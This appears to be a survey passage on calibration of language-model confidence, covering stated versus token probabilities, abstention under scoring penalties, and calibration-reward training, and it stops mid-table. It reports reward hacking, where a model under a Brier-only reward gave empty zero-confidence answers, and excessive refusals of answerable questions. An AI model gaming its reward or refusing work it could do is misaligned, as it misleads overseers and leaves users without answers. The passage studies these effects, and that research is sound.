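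*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* summarises a finding by Miao and Ungar (2026) that a model's activations encode both how likely its answer is to be right and how much confidence it will state. The two are encoded along perpendicular directions, and moving the activations along one leaves the other quantity unchanged. This would explain how stated confidence can fail to reflect an error that is detectable in the activations.

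### The argument that they measure different things

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue against expecting stated probabilities to match token probabilities, because a stated probability is about the world and a token probability is about which words the model will produce.

Their example is a biased coin. Say it lands heads 60% of the time. A model trained to imitate text should write "heads" as often as people do in that context, and people may favour the word whatever the coin does. A model trained to predict the toss correctly should write "heads" every time, which makes it right 60% of the time. If it wrote "heads" on only 60% of occasions, it would be right less often:

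$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

So a model that predicts as well as possible gives "heads" a token probability of 1, and 60% appears only if someone asks for the probability itself.

The same reasoning applies to facts. A model that gives "Michio Sugeno" a 40% chance of being right, and every other name a lower chance, should still answer "Michio Sugeno" every time if its training rewards accuracy. Its token probability for that name will be near 1 and look badly overconfident. Wagner and Abend call it a category error to treat this as miscalibration. They make the same objection to work that treats the spread of a model's answers as its real uncertainty and then faults the model for wording its answers too firmly or too cautiously.

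Pretraining does not push a model to commit to one answer, but the model still learns what writers tend to mention and leave out. Language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention the colour of a yellow one. Token frequencies match the facts only where people report them without this kind of selection.

Those who use token probabilities as confidence reply, in effect, that they work, and both Plaut and colleagues' multiple-choice results and Kim and Kang's free-text results support this for ranking answers. AUROC is well above 0.5 in most of these models. It would be 0.5 if tuning had pushed every best guess to a probability of 1, because all the answers would tie. One reason may be that developers usually penalise a model during tuning for moving too far from its pretrained probabilities, as Wagner and Abend themselves mention, so some of the original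 spread survives.

The argument is therefore convincing about the scale of token probabilities but much less so about their ranking. A token probability of 0.95 from a tuned model shouldn't be read as a 95% chance of being right, but an answer with 0.95 is still more likely to be right than one with 0.6. Wagner and Abend accept that current models often state poor probabilities. They claim that better training can fix this without conflicting with the goal of answering correctly, whereas spreading out the token probabilities would make the answers worse.

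### Confidence in an answer or in a question

A stated confidence of 70% can also mean either that this particular answer has a 70% chance of being right, or that 70% of the model's answers would be right if someone asked the question many times. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, use the term "capability calibration" for the match between confidence and the second quantity.

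Let μ be the share of correct answers over many samples. The expected Brier score on a single answer is the squared gap between the stated confidence and μ, plus μ(1 − μ), as in the proof that the Brier score is proper. Capability calibration counts only the squared gap.

A model with μ = 0.7 that states 0.7 has an error of 0 by the capability standard. Scored against single answers, its average error is 0.21, all of it due to the randomness of sampling. To score better on single answers, the model's stated confidence would have to change with the answer and be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

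Yang and colleagues asked three open models how likely they were to answer each question correctly, without showing them an answer. They compared the probability each model stated with the probability it assigned to "Yes" over "No". The second measure is a variant of P(True) that is closer to P(IK). The figures below are squared errors against μ on TriviaQA, before and after recalibration on marked questions, so lower is better.

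| Model | Verbalised | P(True) variant | Verbalised, recalibrated | P(True) variant, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.120 | 0.244 | 0.081 | 0.142 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.246 | 0.325 | 0.166 | 0.148 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.272 | 0.170 | 0.184 | 0.167 |

Verbalised confidence is clearly better than token probabilities for gpt-oss-20b and worse for Olmo. For Qwen3-8B it is better at first but worse by the end, so its initial lead came from the scale of the numbers. Results vary so much across these three models on one dataset that a general ranking of the two signals looks unlikely to hold.

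### The models left out

Most of the controlled evidence comes from open models with fewer than 35 billion parameters, answering without reasoning first. *I-CALM* (2026) could compare stated confidence with the probability of an answer letter in GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, because OpenAI's interface returns token probabilities for it. Several leading models now return no token probabilities, so outsiders can't repeat Kim and Kang's experiment on them.

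Access to token probabilities alone wouldn't solve the problem for reasoning models. The final answer has usually already appeared in the model's reasoning, so its tokens will probably have a probability near 1 even if another attempt would produce a different answer. Answer agreement avoids this because the model reasons afresh in each attempt. It also needs only the text, so testers can still compare it with verbalised confidence in the newest models, as Tian and colleagues did with earlier models in 2023.

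## Whether models abstain more when errors cost more

A stated confidence prevents errors only if someone acts on it. A program can withhold every answer whose stated confidence is below a threshold, or the model can decline to answer. The same threshold applies in both cases, t = L/(1+L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer, so a model that can weigh its own uncertainty should decline more often as L rises. Several research groups have told models the penalty and counted how often they decline.

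### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students sitting an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. An unsure student should guess, since a guess might earn the point. They imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The model that always guesses scores higher on any test marked by plain accuracy, which sets the penalty L for a wrong answer at zero.

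Developers use benchmark results to choose training data and methods, so a scoring bias towards guessing can end up in the models. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this bias with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. With no scoring rule in the prompt, o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the other 63.2%. A leaderboard ranked by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini did slightly better, getting 21.8% right against 20.2%, which indicates that its earlier score was lower because it declined more often rather than because it knew less.

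They examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards to find out how common this scoring is. Nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so a guess may still score higher than "I don't know". The survey is small, and a few of the ten benchmarks, such as a test of following formatting instructions, give a model little to be unsure about. But the survey covers tests that OpenAI and Google cite when they release models.

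SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience do count abstentions separately. Kalai and colleagues argue that a few such tests can't offset the incentive to guess that the main leaderboards create, so those leaderboards have to change. They have shown that the incentive exists, but not how strongly developers respond to it. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer most of SimpleQA Verified, so a developer can evidently release a model that loses a lot of accuracy by abstaining.

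Kalai and colleagues trace some errors to pretraining, before scoring has any effect. They prove that, for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a calibrated pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

### Stating the penalty in the question

The proposed remedy is the open rubric, which puts the scoring rule in the question. For L = 1, the prompt could state the points and the 50% threshold, and for L = 0 it could tell the model to make its best guess. Benchmarks could keep their existing questions, and models would no longer have to choose between scoring well and honestly saying "I don't know".

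They tested the idea on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They expressed each penalty as the equivalent credit for abstaining. They also tried a simple method for reducing errors, in which the model answers twice, gives the first answer if it judges that the two agree, and otherwise abstains.

| Model | Accuracy, no rubric | Same, with mitigation | Score at L = 1, rubric stated | Same, with mitigation |
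|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Without a rubric, the mitigation lowers every model's accuracy, but it also cuts GPT-5's error rate from 44% to 14%. The error rate is the difference between accuracy and the score Kalai and colleagues gave the same replies at L = 1. Per hundred questions, GPT-5 made about 30 fewer errors and gave 7 fewer right answers, so a developer who rejected the mitigation on accuracy alone would be making a bad decision. With the rubric stated at L = 1, the mitigation raises GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

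The mitigation also helped a little at L = 0, but abstaining has no benefit when errors carry no penalty, so there the model picked the better of its two responses instead. The experiment therefore shows that open rubrics reward a method that adapts to the penalty, which is a weaker result than showing that one fixed method wins at every penalty.

Stating the rule also changed the models' behaviour without the mitigation. At L = 1, GPT-5's replies scored 0.05 with no rubric and 0.18 with the open rubric, while Grok 4's scored 0.02 and 0.22. With one exception, the models also declined more often as the stated threshold rose.

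The models still declined far too rarely. Without the mitigation, all four scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9, so each would have scored higher by never answering. Fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were therefore right at L = 3, and fewer than 90% at L = 9.

Kalai and colleagues point out that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests without a rubric are closer to ordinary use. Someone who asks how many people a lift can safely carry won't add a scoring rule, so the model has to infer that a mistake would be serious. An open rubric doesn't test that ability or allow for hedged answers such as "I would guess", which many users would prefer to a refusal.

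### Penalties of up to 100 points

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models abstained hardly more often when the penalty for a wrong answer rose. They used a test called RiskEval on ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions come from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which is meant to challenge experts, GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The prompt gives the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and "ABSTAIN", and asks for an answer and a numerical confidence. It doesn't state the confidence below which abstaining would score better, so the model has to work that out from the penalty.

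The penalties for wrong answers went up to 100, where a model should answer only if it is 99% sure. The models still answered almost every question. Their stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, so higher confidence doesn't explain why they kept answering. A second prompt, which told them to base the decision on their confidence and abstain if it was too low, made almost no difference.

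Wang and colleagues conclude that models can report their uncertainty but don't act on it. But on HLE, much of the problem is that the stated confidence is wrong. GPT-4.1-mini stated 91% confidence on average, with an ECE of 0.84, so nearly all of its confident answers were wrong. Even if it had followed the scoring rule perfectly based on its stated confidence, it would still have answered most questions until the penalty for a wrong answer reached about 10.

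The GPQA results support their conclusion much better. At penalties of 10 and above, GPT-5-mini was fairly well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.09. Its stated confidence averaged 86%, and GPT-5-nano's averaged 68%, while the thresholds for answering were between 91% and 99%. Both models usually answered even when their stated confidence was below the threshold. Their decisions to answer or abstain agreed with their stated confidence on only 16% of the questions for GPT-5-mini and 0.5% for GPT-5-nano.

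Agreement was much higher at low penalties, but this doesn't show that the models were following the rule there, because a model that always answers and always states 90% confidence will agree with the rule at every threshold up to 0.9.

### The same rule in small open models

Moon gave Kalai and colleagues' rule to 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) from four fully open families of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon used 500 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from PopQA, which asks about both famous and obscure subjects.

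On the 500 questions Moon used for the main comparison, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points. Models also declined some questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one. This happened on 13.5% of all the questions on average, and on 40% for one checkpoint. The two decisions are inconsistent if the model's estimate of its chance of being right stayed the same, but the rule itself might have changed that estimate.

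A model might fail to follow the rule because it has no good estimate of its chance of being right. Moon therefore used a prompt that showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. With a stated probability of 70%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. The average rose to 0.18 when the prompt posed the same choice without a question or answer.

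Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, reached 0.46 and 0.31 when Moon supplied the probability. When they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rate by only about 3 points, so being able to compare two numbers in a prompt evidently isn't enough to make a model adjust how often it abstains.

### Models, prompts or questions

| Study | Models | Questions | Rule in the prompt | Abstention as the stakes rise |
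|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | Four frontier reasoning models | SimpleQA | Threshold and credit for abstaining | Rises, but too little |
| Wang and colleagues | Ten, from Gemma 3n to Gemini 3 Flash | HLE, GPQA, GSM8K | Penalty only | Nearly flat |
| Moon | 12 checkpoints of 3 to 8 billion parameters | TriviaQA, PopQA | Same as Kalai and colleagues | Falls slightly |
| *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* | GPT-4o and three others | SimpleQA as multiple choice | Threshold, after a silent confidence rating | Rises |

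Kalai and colleagues' result most likely differs from Moon's because the models differ. Moon used the same rule and also ran the four finished small models on 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified. They scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, as the frontier models did, but none of them declined detectably more often at 0.9 than at 0.75, whereas the frontier models did. Size alone may not explain this, since two models with 32 billion parameters responded no better to the higher threshold. The frontier models also reason before they answer, and nobody has separated the effect of reasoning from that of size.

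GPT-5-mini declined 63% of SimpleQA questions with no penalty stated, but in RiskEval it kept answering HLE and GPQA questions at penalties of up to 100. This makes it harder to attribute RiskEval's finding, that abstention stayed flat as penalties rose, to the models. The difference must come from either the prompt or the type of question.

The prompt is a likely cause. RiskEval's instructions offer the option to abstain but also include "Provide your best answer", which encourages the model to answer. They also leave the model to work out from the penalty how confident it should be before answering. Moon cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which frontier models did refuse more as a stated penalty grew, though less than the scoring warranted. Those models made better choices when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

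How often a model abstains can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B, which declined under 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. With 13 of 20 paraphrases of that prompt, Gemma declined more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. RiskEval used two prompts that differ by a couple of sentences, so its result may not extend to other wordings.

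The type of question could matter too. SimpleQA asks for facts that a model either can or can't recall, while HLE and GPQA questions often require reasoning, which tends to end in an answer even when it is unsound. None of these studies gave the same models both kinds of question under the same prompt, so the relative effects of prompt and question type are still unknown.

### What offering "I don't know" does

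Mentioning the option to abstain affects abstention much more than changing the penalty does. Moon added one line to the prompt, telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The table gives abstention rates in per cent.

| Model | No rule | No rule, line added | t = 0.75 | t = 0.75, line added | t = 0.9, line added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 checkpoints | 4 | 54 | 20 | 91 | 92 |
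| OLMo 3 7B | 12 | 58 | 70 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2 | 23 | 4 | 76 | 78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 42 | 17 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 18 | 16 | 40 | 41 |

The line raised average abstention from 4% to 54% with no scoring rule, and from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75, which left little room for a higher threshold to increase it further. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 had more room to increase, but their rates barely changed between t = 0.75 and t = 0.9.

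The added line names the option to abstain and also restricts the form of the reply, and either could have caused the increase. Other wordings at t = 0.75 suggest that naming the option matters more. Asking for a short reply without mentioning abstention lowered the abstention rate to 9%. A sentence that permitted abstaining but gave no threshold produced a rate of 55%. Two paraphrases of the full rule, which should have been equivalent, produced rates of 35% and 10%.

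The extra refusals were often excessive. With the line added and t = 0.5, OLMo 3 7B declined 483 of 500 questions. When Moon made it answer those 483, it got 32% (about 155) right. A model that could identify its better answers would have given many of these correct ones.

An evaluation that reports only the refusal rate at one strict threshold would make these small models look very cautious. Testing at two or more thresholds shows that they aren't responding to the threshold's value.

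### Applying the threshold afterwards

When a model doesn't act on its stated confidence, a program can. Wang and colleagues replaced each model's decision to answer or abstain with a rule that kept the answer only if the model's stated confidence reached the threshold. The table shows average scores at penalties of 10 and above, divided by 1 + L to put different penalties on one scale, where never answering scores 0.

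| Model | HLE, own decisions | HLE, rule applied | GPQA, own decisions | GPQA, rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | −0.610 | −0.033 | −0.107 | 0.002 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.775 | −0.462 | −0.149 | −0.058 |

The gains are large, but they come almost entirely from abstaining more. On HLE, all ten models still score below zero with the rule applied, so at these penalties, relying on their stated confidence is worse than never answering. On GPQA, the best score is 0.007. GPT-5-nano has the largest gains in the table because its stated confidence was low enough for the rule to withhold nearly all its answers.

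Verbalised confidence is more useful when the penalty for errors is lower. Averaged over all the penalties tested, applying the abstention rule raised GPT-5-mini's score on GPQA from 0.252 to 0.320 and GPT-5-nano's from 0.156 to 0.264. On the easy GSM8K problems, scores had little room to improve, and GPT-5-nano's fell slightly because it stated 81% confidence on average while getting nearly everything right, so the rule withheld correct answers.

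Moon did the same with P(True), first recalibrating it on marked answers. At t = 0.5, where a wrong answer loses one point, the models answered 46% of the questions under this external rule and got 71% of those right, for an average of 0.18 points per question. When the models decided for themselves, using the "I abstain" line, they answered 7% and averaged 0.05 points. At t = 0.75 the two methods were about equal.

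The advantage depended on having marked answers to the same kind of question. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and applied the result to PopQA at t = 0.75, the external rule led to answers on 29% of the questions and a score below zero. Even these two sets of short factual questions weren't similar enough for the calibration to carry over, and someone deploying a system rarely knows how closely its users' questions will resemble the calibration questions.

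### Whether confidence drives refusals

A model that ignores the penalty for errors may still abstain on the questions it is least sure of. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (March 2026) tests this on 1,000 SimpleQA questions turned into multiple choice. The researchers first had each model answer the questions, and recorded both a token-based confidence and a verbal rating for each answer. They then repeated the questions with an option to abstain, and told the models that "it's better to be safe than sorry".

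GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier token-based confidence predicted which questions it declined far better than their difficulty, their topic or the availability of relevant sources did. When its confidence was 10 percentage points higher, it was about 12 points less likely to decline.

Verbalised confidence also predicted refusals, even after the researchers accounted for token-based confidence. This held in all four models, both when they were free to choose whether to abstain and when they were instructed to use a threshold. The two measures were only moderately correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict whether the model would abstain beyond what the other could predict. Verbalised confidence predicted correctness less well than token-based confidence did. A refusal can therefore reflect a self-assessment that has limited connection with correctness. This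 fits Kumaran's finding that stated confidence tracks commitment to an answer better than it tracks accuracy.

To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers altered activations in Gemma 3 27B. They took the difference between its activations on questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and those where the preference was weak, then added or subtracted that difference as the model processed new questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions with no change, 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

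This shows that the model's internal state before it replies controls whether it declines. It is less clear that this state is confidence in the ordinary sense, because its definition depends partly on how much probability the model gave to abstaining. The analysis attributes about two thirds of the effect to a shift in probability between the answers and the option to abstain, and about a quarter to a change in the decision rule. Pushing the model towards low confidence also did little to make its remaining answers more reliable. Accuracy on answered questions was 59.2% at one extreme and 53.7% at the other.

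GPT-4o declined more often as the explicit threshold in the prompt rose, but it was far too cautious. When it had 80% confidence in an answer, it declined half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. The study left out Llama 3.1 70B, which declined just 4% of questions when allowed to abstain, so the results describe models that already abstain fairly often.

In Moon's small models, the link between confidence and refusals was much weaker. The models answered only 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. This difference disappeared when a program marked the answers by matching exact answers and phrases.

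Taken together with RiskEval, this suggests that confidence influences which questions a model declines, while the prompt largely determines how many.

### Questions with no answer

A model may also answer despite having signs that it should decline. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of ten small models that push them toward answering or declining. Their questions included ones with no known answer and ones whose accompanying text lacked the needed information. They compared the model's scores, just before it replied, for the most likely token to begin an answer and the most likely token to begin a refusal. The higher score matched what the model then did about 98% of the time.

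In each model, a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total, had a large influence on this difference. Components that made an answer more likely tended to be in earlier layers, and those that made a refusal more likely in later ones. With the later components strengthened, the models would answer 20% of unanswerable questions instead of 30%, but would decline 42% of answerable ones instead of 32%. Raising or lowering a cut-off for answering involves much the same trade-off.

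A classifier trained on the signals from these components did better than the models' own decisions, cutting wrongful refusals from 32% to 13%. So the signals contained usable information that the models' replies didn't reflect. What the components do is less certain, because removing the ones that supposedly promote answering made the models answer more. Nguyen and colleagues also restrict their claims to unanswerable questions. Recognising that a text doesn't contain the answer is a different task from doubting a name recalled from memory, so the circuit may not explain wrong answers on SimpleQA.

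### What a refusal rate measures

A refusal rate would measure lack of knowledge if models declined exactly the questions they would get wrong. We can check this roughly by comparing each model's results when it may decline with its results when it has to answer. The last column below estimates the share of declined questions that each model would have got right. For three of the models, the estimate is the rise in right answers divided by the fall in refusals. For Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o, the estimate assumes that no refusals remained when the model had to answer.

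| Model and test | Declined | Declined questions it could get right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, SimpleQA | 63% | About 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, SimpleQA | 33% | About 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B, TriviaQA and PopQA, "I abstain" line, t = 0.5 | 97% | 32% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA as multiple choice | 57% | About 60% |

GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o declined similar shares of the questions, but GPT-5-mini mostly declined ones it couldn't answer. GPT-4o would have got more than half of its declined questions right, partly because four options make guessing easier. Declining 57% of the questions raised its accuracy on the rest only from 63.7% to 69.1%. It gave 30 right answers per hundred questions, compared with about 28 if it had declined the same number at random. GPT-4o declined mostly because the prompt recommended caution.

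Even GPT-5-mini, which chose its refusals well, declined only 1.5% of SimpleQA questions when told to guess, down from 63%, although its knowledge was the same. A refusal rate therefore mainly measures how a model responds to a particular instruction. Its confidence and knowledge have to be inferred by comparing which questions it declines and what it answers when it can't decline.

The number of abstentions counted can also depend on how replies are graded. The grading model classed about 20% of Moon's replies to the unmodified rule as abstentions, but more than a third of those didn't declare an abstention in their first sentence. A program that searched only the first sentence for phrases such as "I abstain" would have missed them.

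## Training models to state calibrated confidence

Poor verbalised confidence could be a fixed limit of language models or a result of how developers train them. Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. The model writes several replies to each question, a program scores each reply 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. A wrong answer scores 0 whether the model states 5% or 100% confidence, so this training gives the model no incentive to state its confidence accurately.

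In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, in this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several supplied paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. But when asked for its confidence, the trained model consistently gave 85% to 100%, and these values had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than random. Before this training, the AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.54.

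### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Their alternative is RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and a confidence q, and the reward is the usual score minus the Brier penalty. With z = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

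$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when q = p, so whatever answer the model gives, it earns the most on average by stating the true probability. An honest report earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right. If "Michio Sugeno" has a 60% chance of being right and another name has 30%, honest reports earn an average of 0.36 and 0.09 respectively.

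This second incentive disappears without the z at the front. Under the Brier penalty alone, honestly reporting confidence p gives an expected reward of −p(1 − p), so "Michio Sugeno" at 60% scores −0.24 on average. "Napoleon" at 0% scores 0, because the answer is certainly wrong and the stated confidence matches. Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model already trained for accuracy. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made its calibration perfect but reduced its accuracy to zero.

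A variant that applied the Brier penalty only to the part of the reply about confidence kept accuracy at 62%. Its ECE was 0.08, so its stated confidence roughly matched how often it was right, but its AUROC of only 0.53 meant that this confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

### The same reward from abstention

The RLCR reward also follows from the scoring rule that gives credit t for abstaining. A model that answers whenever its confidence q exceeds t earns z at thresholds below q and t at thresholds above it. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its score is

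$$\int_0^q z\,dt + \int_q^1 t\,dt = qz + \frac{1-q^2}{2} = \frac{1 + z - (q-z)^2}{2}$$

where the last step uses the fact that z² = z. This is half the RLCR reward plus a constant, so both give the model the same incentives. The Brier penalty alone averages only the losses from bad decisions to answer or abstain, which a model can avoid by never having an answer worth giving. The z term adds back the value of having a right answer.

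Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived their reward in this way after a more direct method failed. They had put a random threshold and the matching penalty into each training prompt and rewarded Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, accordingly. The model learned to refuse more often, even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, but its refusal rate hardly depended on the threshold. Moon found much the same insensitivity in small models prompted with stated penalties.

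Training with a single fixed threshold teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below that threshold. Damani and colleagues gave half a point for abstaining, which set the threshold at 50%. When they then told the trained model to answer every question and state its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR.

### RLCR on new subjects

Damani and colleagues trained models on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of them so that the models would often have reason to be unsure. The RLCR model was about as accurate on HotpotQA as the one trained on the right-or-wrong reward (62% against 63%). They also tested both models on six other datasets without further training. The right-or-wrong model had an AUROC of 0.50 on every test in this table.

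| Test | RLCR accuracy | ECE, right-or-wrong reward | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (training subject) | 62% | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | 12% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 42% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 45% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

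Discrimination improved on every test, and on four of the six new subjects it was at least as good as on HotpotQA. The gain was smaller on SimpleQA and doubtful on GPQA, where the margin of error is 0.05.

Calibration carried over less well. RLCR made ECE worse on CommonsenseQA, because a model that always states about 90% looks well calibrated on a test where it is right 91% of the time. At the two ends of the table, RLCR was overconfident on SimpleQA and underconfident on CommonsenseQA. Its errors imply an average confidence of roughly 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, although accuracy differed by 79 points. This is the hard-easy effect again. The model's confidence ranks answers within a subject fairly well but adjusts far too little when the whole subject becomes easier or harder.

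One SimpleQA question asks who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The answer is Annick Bricaud. The model rewarded only for correctness named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The RLCR model also answered incorrectly, naming a "Dr. David W. Schiedek", but it remarked that he was not a well-known figure in oceanography and stated 25% confidence.

The RLCR prompt asks for a written analysis of possible errors before the confidence, but adding this analysis without the new reward did not produce the same gain. It lowered the right-or-wrong model's average ECE on the new subjects only from 0.46 to 0.39. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.26 without the analysis and 0.21 with it.

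On HotpotQA, the training subject, the average probability of the right-or-wrong model's answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 for RLCR's stated confidence, though the token probability had an ECE of 0.36. Averaged over the new subjects, RLCR's stated confidence had the higher AUROC, at 0.68 against 0.60.

The results also depend on the training data and the model. After RLCR training on 15,000 mathematics problems instead of HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.67 on TriviaQA but 0.52 on SimpleQA, so almost none of the gain carried over to SimpleQA's harder factual questions. When OLMo 2 7B was trained on HotpotQA, its ECE on that dataset was 0.09, compared with 0.38, but its AUROC was only 0.58, compared with 0.51, so most of the improvement was in the average level of confidence.

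### From mathematics to SimpleQA

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with the same reward on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems, its AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.90. Training with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward raised it to 0.79, so most of the gain came from the reward for confidence. GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.71 on the same problems, although it solved 68% of them, compared with 40% for the small model.

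They then gave the model SimpleQA questions without training it on factual recall. The calibration error below is a smoothed form of ECE that doesn't depend on a choice of bins.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before training | 6% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, after training | 6% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 0.45 | 0.56 |
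| Grok 4 | 49% | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 31% | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 0.10 | 0.84 |

The small trained model's calibration error matches that of Gemini 2.5 Pro but is clearly worse than Grok 4's, although Wu and colleagues describe it as on a par with both. Both the trained model's error and Gemini's are very large, so the match is not a sign of good calibration. Gemini must have stated close to 100% confidence on nearly everything while being right 55% of the time. The trained model must have stated about 50% on average while being right 6% of the time. If it had withheld answers below 50% confidence, it would still have answered at least 40% of the questions wrongly. If it had stated 6% for every answer, its Brier score would have been about 0.05 instead of 0.34.

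The rise in AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70 is better evidence of useful transfer. The model knew almost none of the answers, but training on mathematics problems had taught it to give higher confidence to the few it did know. RLCR training on mathematics had no such effect on SimpleQA in Qwen2.5-7B. The two experiments differ in model, data and training method, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

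Wu and colleagues also tested an unstated measure of confidence, the predictions of a second network called a critic. Their training algorithm uses the critic to predict the reward a reply will get. With an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, this prediction estimates the chance that the reply is right. On BeyondAIME, the critic had a calibration error of 0.06, compared with 0.18 for stated confidence. On SimpleQA, its calibration error was much higher than that of stated confidence (0.67 against 0.46), although its AUROC was slightly higher, at 0.73.

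### ConfTuner

Reinforcement learning is expensive, and it scores only the confidence the model happened to write. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, replaced it with a direct loss on the confidence token. The model answers the question, and the program reads the probability w_i that it assigns to each possible confidence i from 0 to 100. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

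$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

This is the Brier score the model would get on average if it drew its confidence from those probabilities. Over many questions, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the confidence level closest to its true chance of being right. The method doesn't need an estimate of that chance, which Lin and colleagues had to measure first for their arithmetic training.

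Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 HotpotQA answers, which took about four minutes on four graphics processors. The table gives averages calculated from their results on four datasets not used in training (GSM8K, TriviaQA, StrategyQA and TruthfulQA).

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
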